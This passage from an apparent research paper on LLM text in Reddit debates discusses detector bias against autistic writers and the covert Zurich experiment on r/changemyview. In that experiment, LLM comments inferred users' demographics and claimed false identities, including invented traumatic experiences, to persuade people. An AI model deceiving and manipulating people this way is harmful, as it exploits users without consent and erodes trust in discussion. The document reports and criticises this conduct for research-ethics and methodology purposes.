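The study should never name suspected LLM users. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), a detector flagged as AI-generated 1.9 percent of Reddit posts by probably autistic writers and 1.5 percent of posts by others. Some of the flagged posts may really have been written by AI, so the gap doesn't prove bias. But a public accusation could harm a writer in a way that estimating the share of AI-written posts in a whole forum does not.

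### The covert experiment on r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted LLM-written comments on r/changemyview without telling the people who read and answered them. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes what happened and analyses the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. For some comments, other LLMs had inferred the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts. In 43 percent of the comments, the LLM claimed an identity, such as survivor or professional.

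The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users in April. Reddit banned the researchers' accounts, and its chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Users objected that nobody had asked for their consent, that the forum forbade undisclosed automation, and that the LLM had invented traumatic experiences. Some also questioned the science, because the researchers couldn't be sure the accounts they were trying to persuade belonged to people.

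A study of existing comments doesn't deceive anyone in this way. To test how an LLM changes framing, researchers can ask volunteers to use an openly labelled writing tool, with the moderators' agreement if the study takes place on a forum. This is somewhat less realistic, since people who know about the tool may behave differently, but it avoids experimenting on strangers without their knowledge.

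The released comments are rare examples of text from real debates that is known to come from LLMs. Using them could seem to reward the original deception. Jaidka and Ahmed reply that ignoring such episodes doesn't reduce the risk from persuasive AI. The moderators also had Reddit's permission to release the comments.

However, the comments represent ordinary LLM use poorly. The Zurich team generated 16 candidates for each post and had an LLM choose the one to publish, and one of the models had been trained on comments that had won deltas. The release doesn't label the comments by model. A reference corpus of these comments, which were selected to persuade, would probably misestimate how often ordinary users' LLM comments contain a given word or frame.

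Jaidka and Ahmed found that 75 percent of the AI-written comments cited outside sources such as studies or laws, whereas in earlier research most human comments on the forum made no claim to authority. But the human figures come from other threads, and a Llama model labelled the comments, some of which another Llama model had written.

Comparing comments within the same thread would be more informative, and Jaidka and Ahmed call this a priority. The LLM comments appeared in 1,515 threads, where human commenters were mostly arguing against the same opinion at the same time. A researcher could select human replies of similar length that were posted before the LLM's comment, so that it couldn't have influenced them. People could then label the frames without knowing which comments came from LLMs. The proposition, stance and news would be nearly the same for both sets of comments, so differences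 in framing would be easier to attribute to the LLMs and the way the Zurich team used them.
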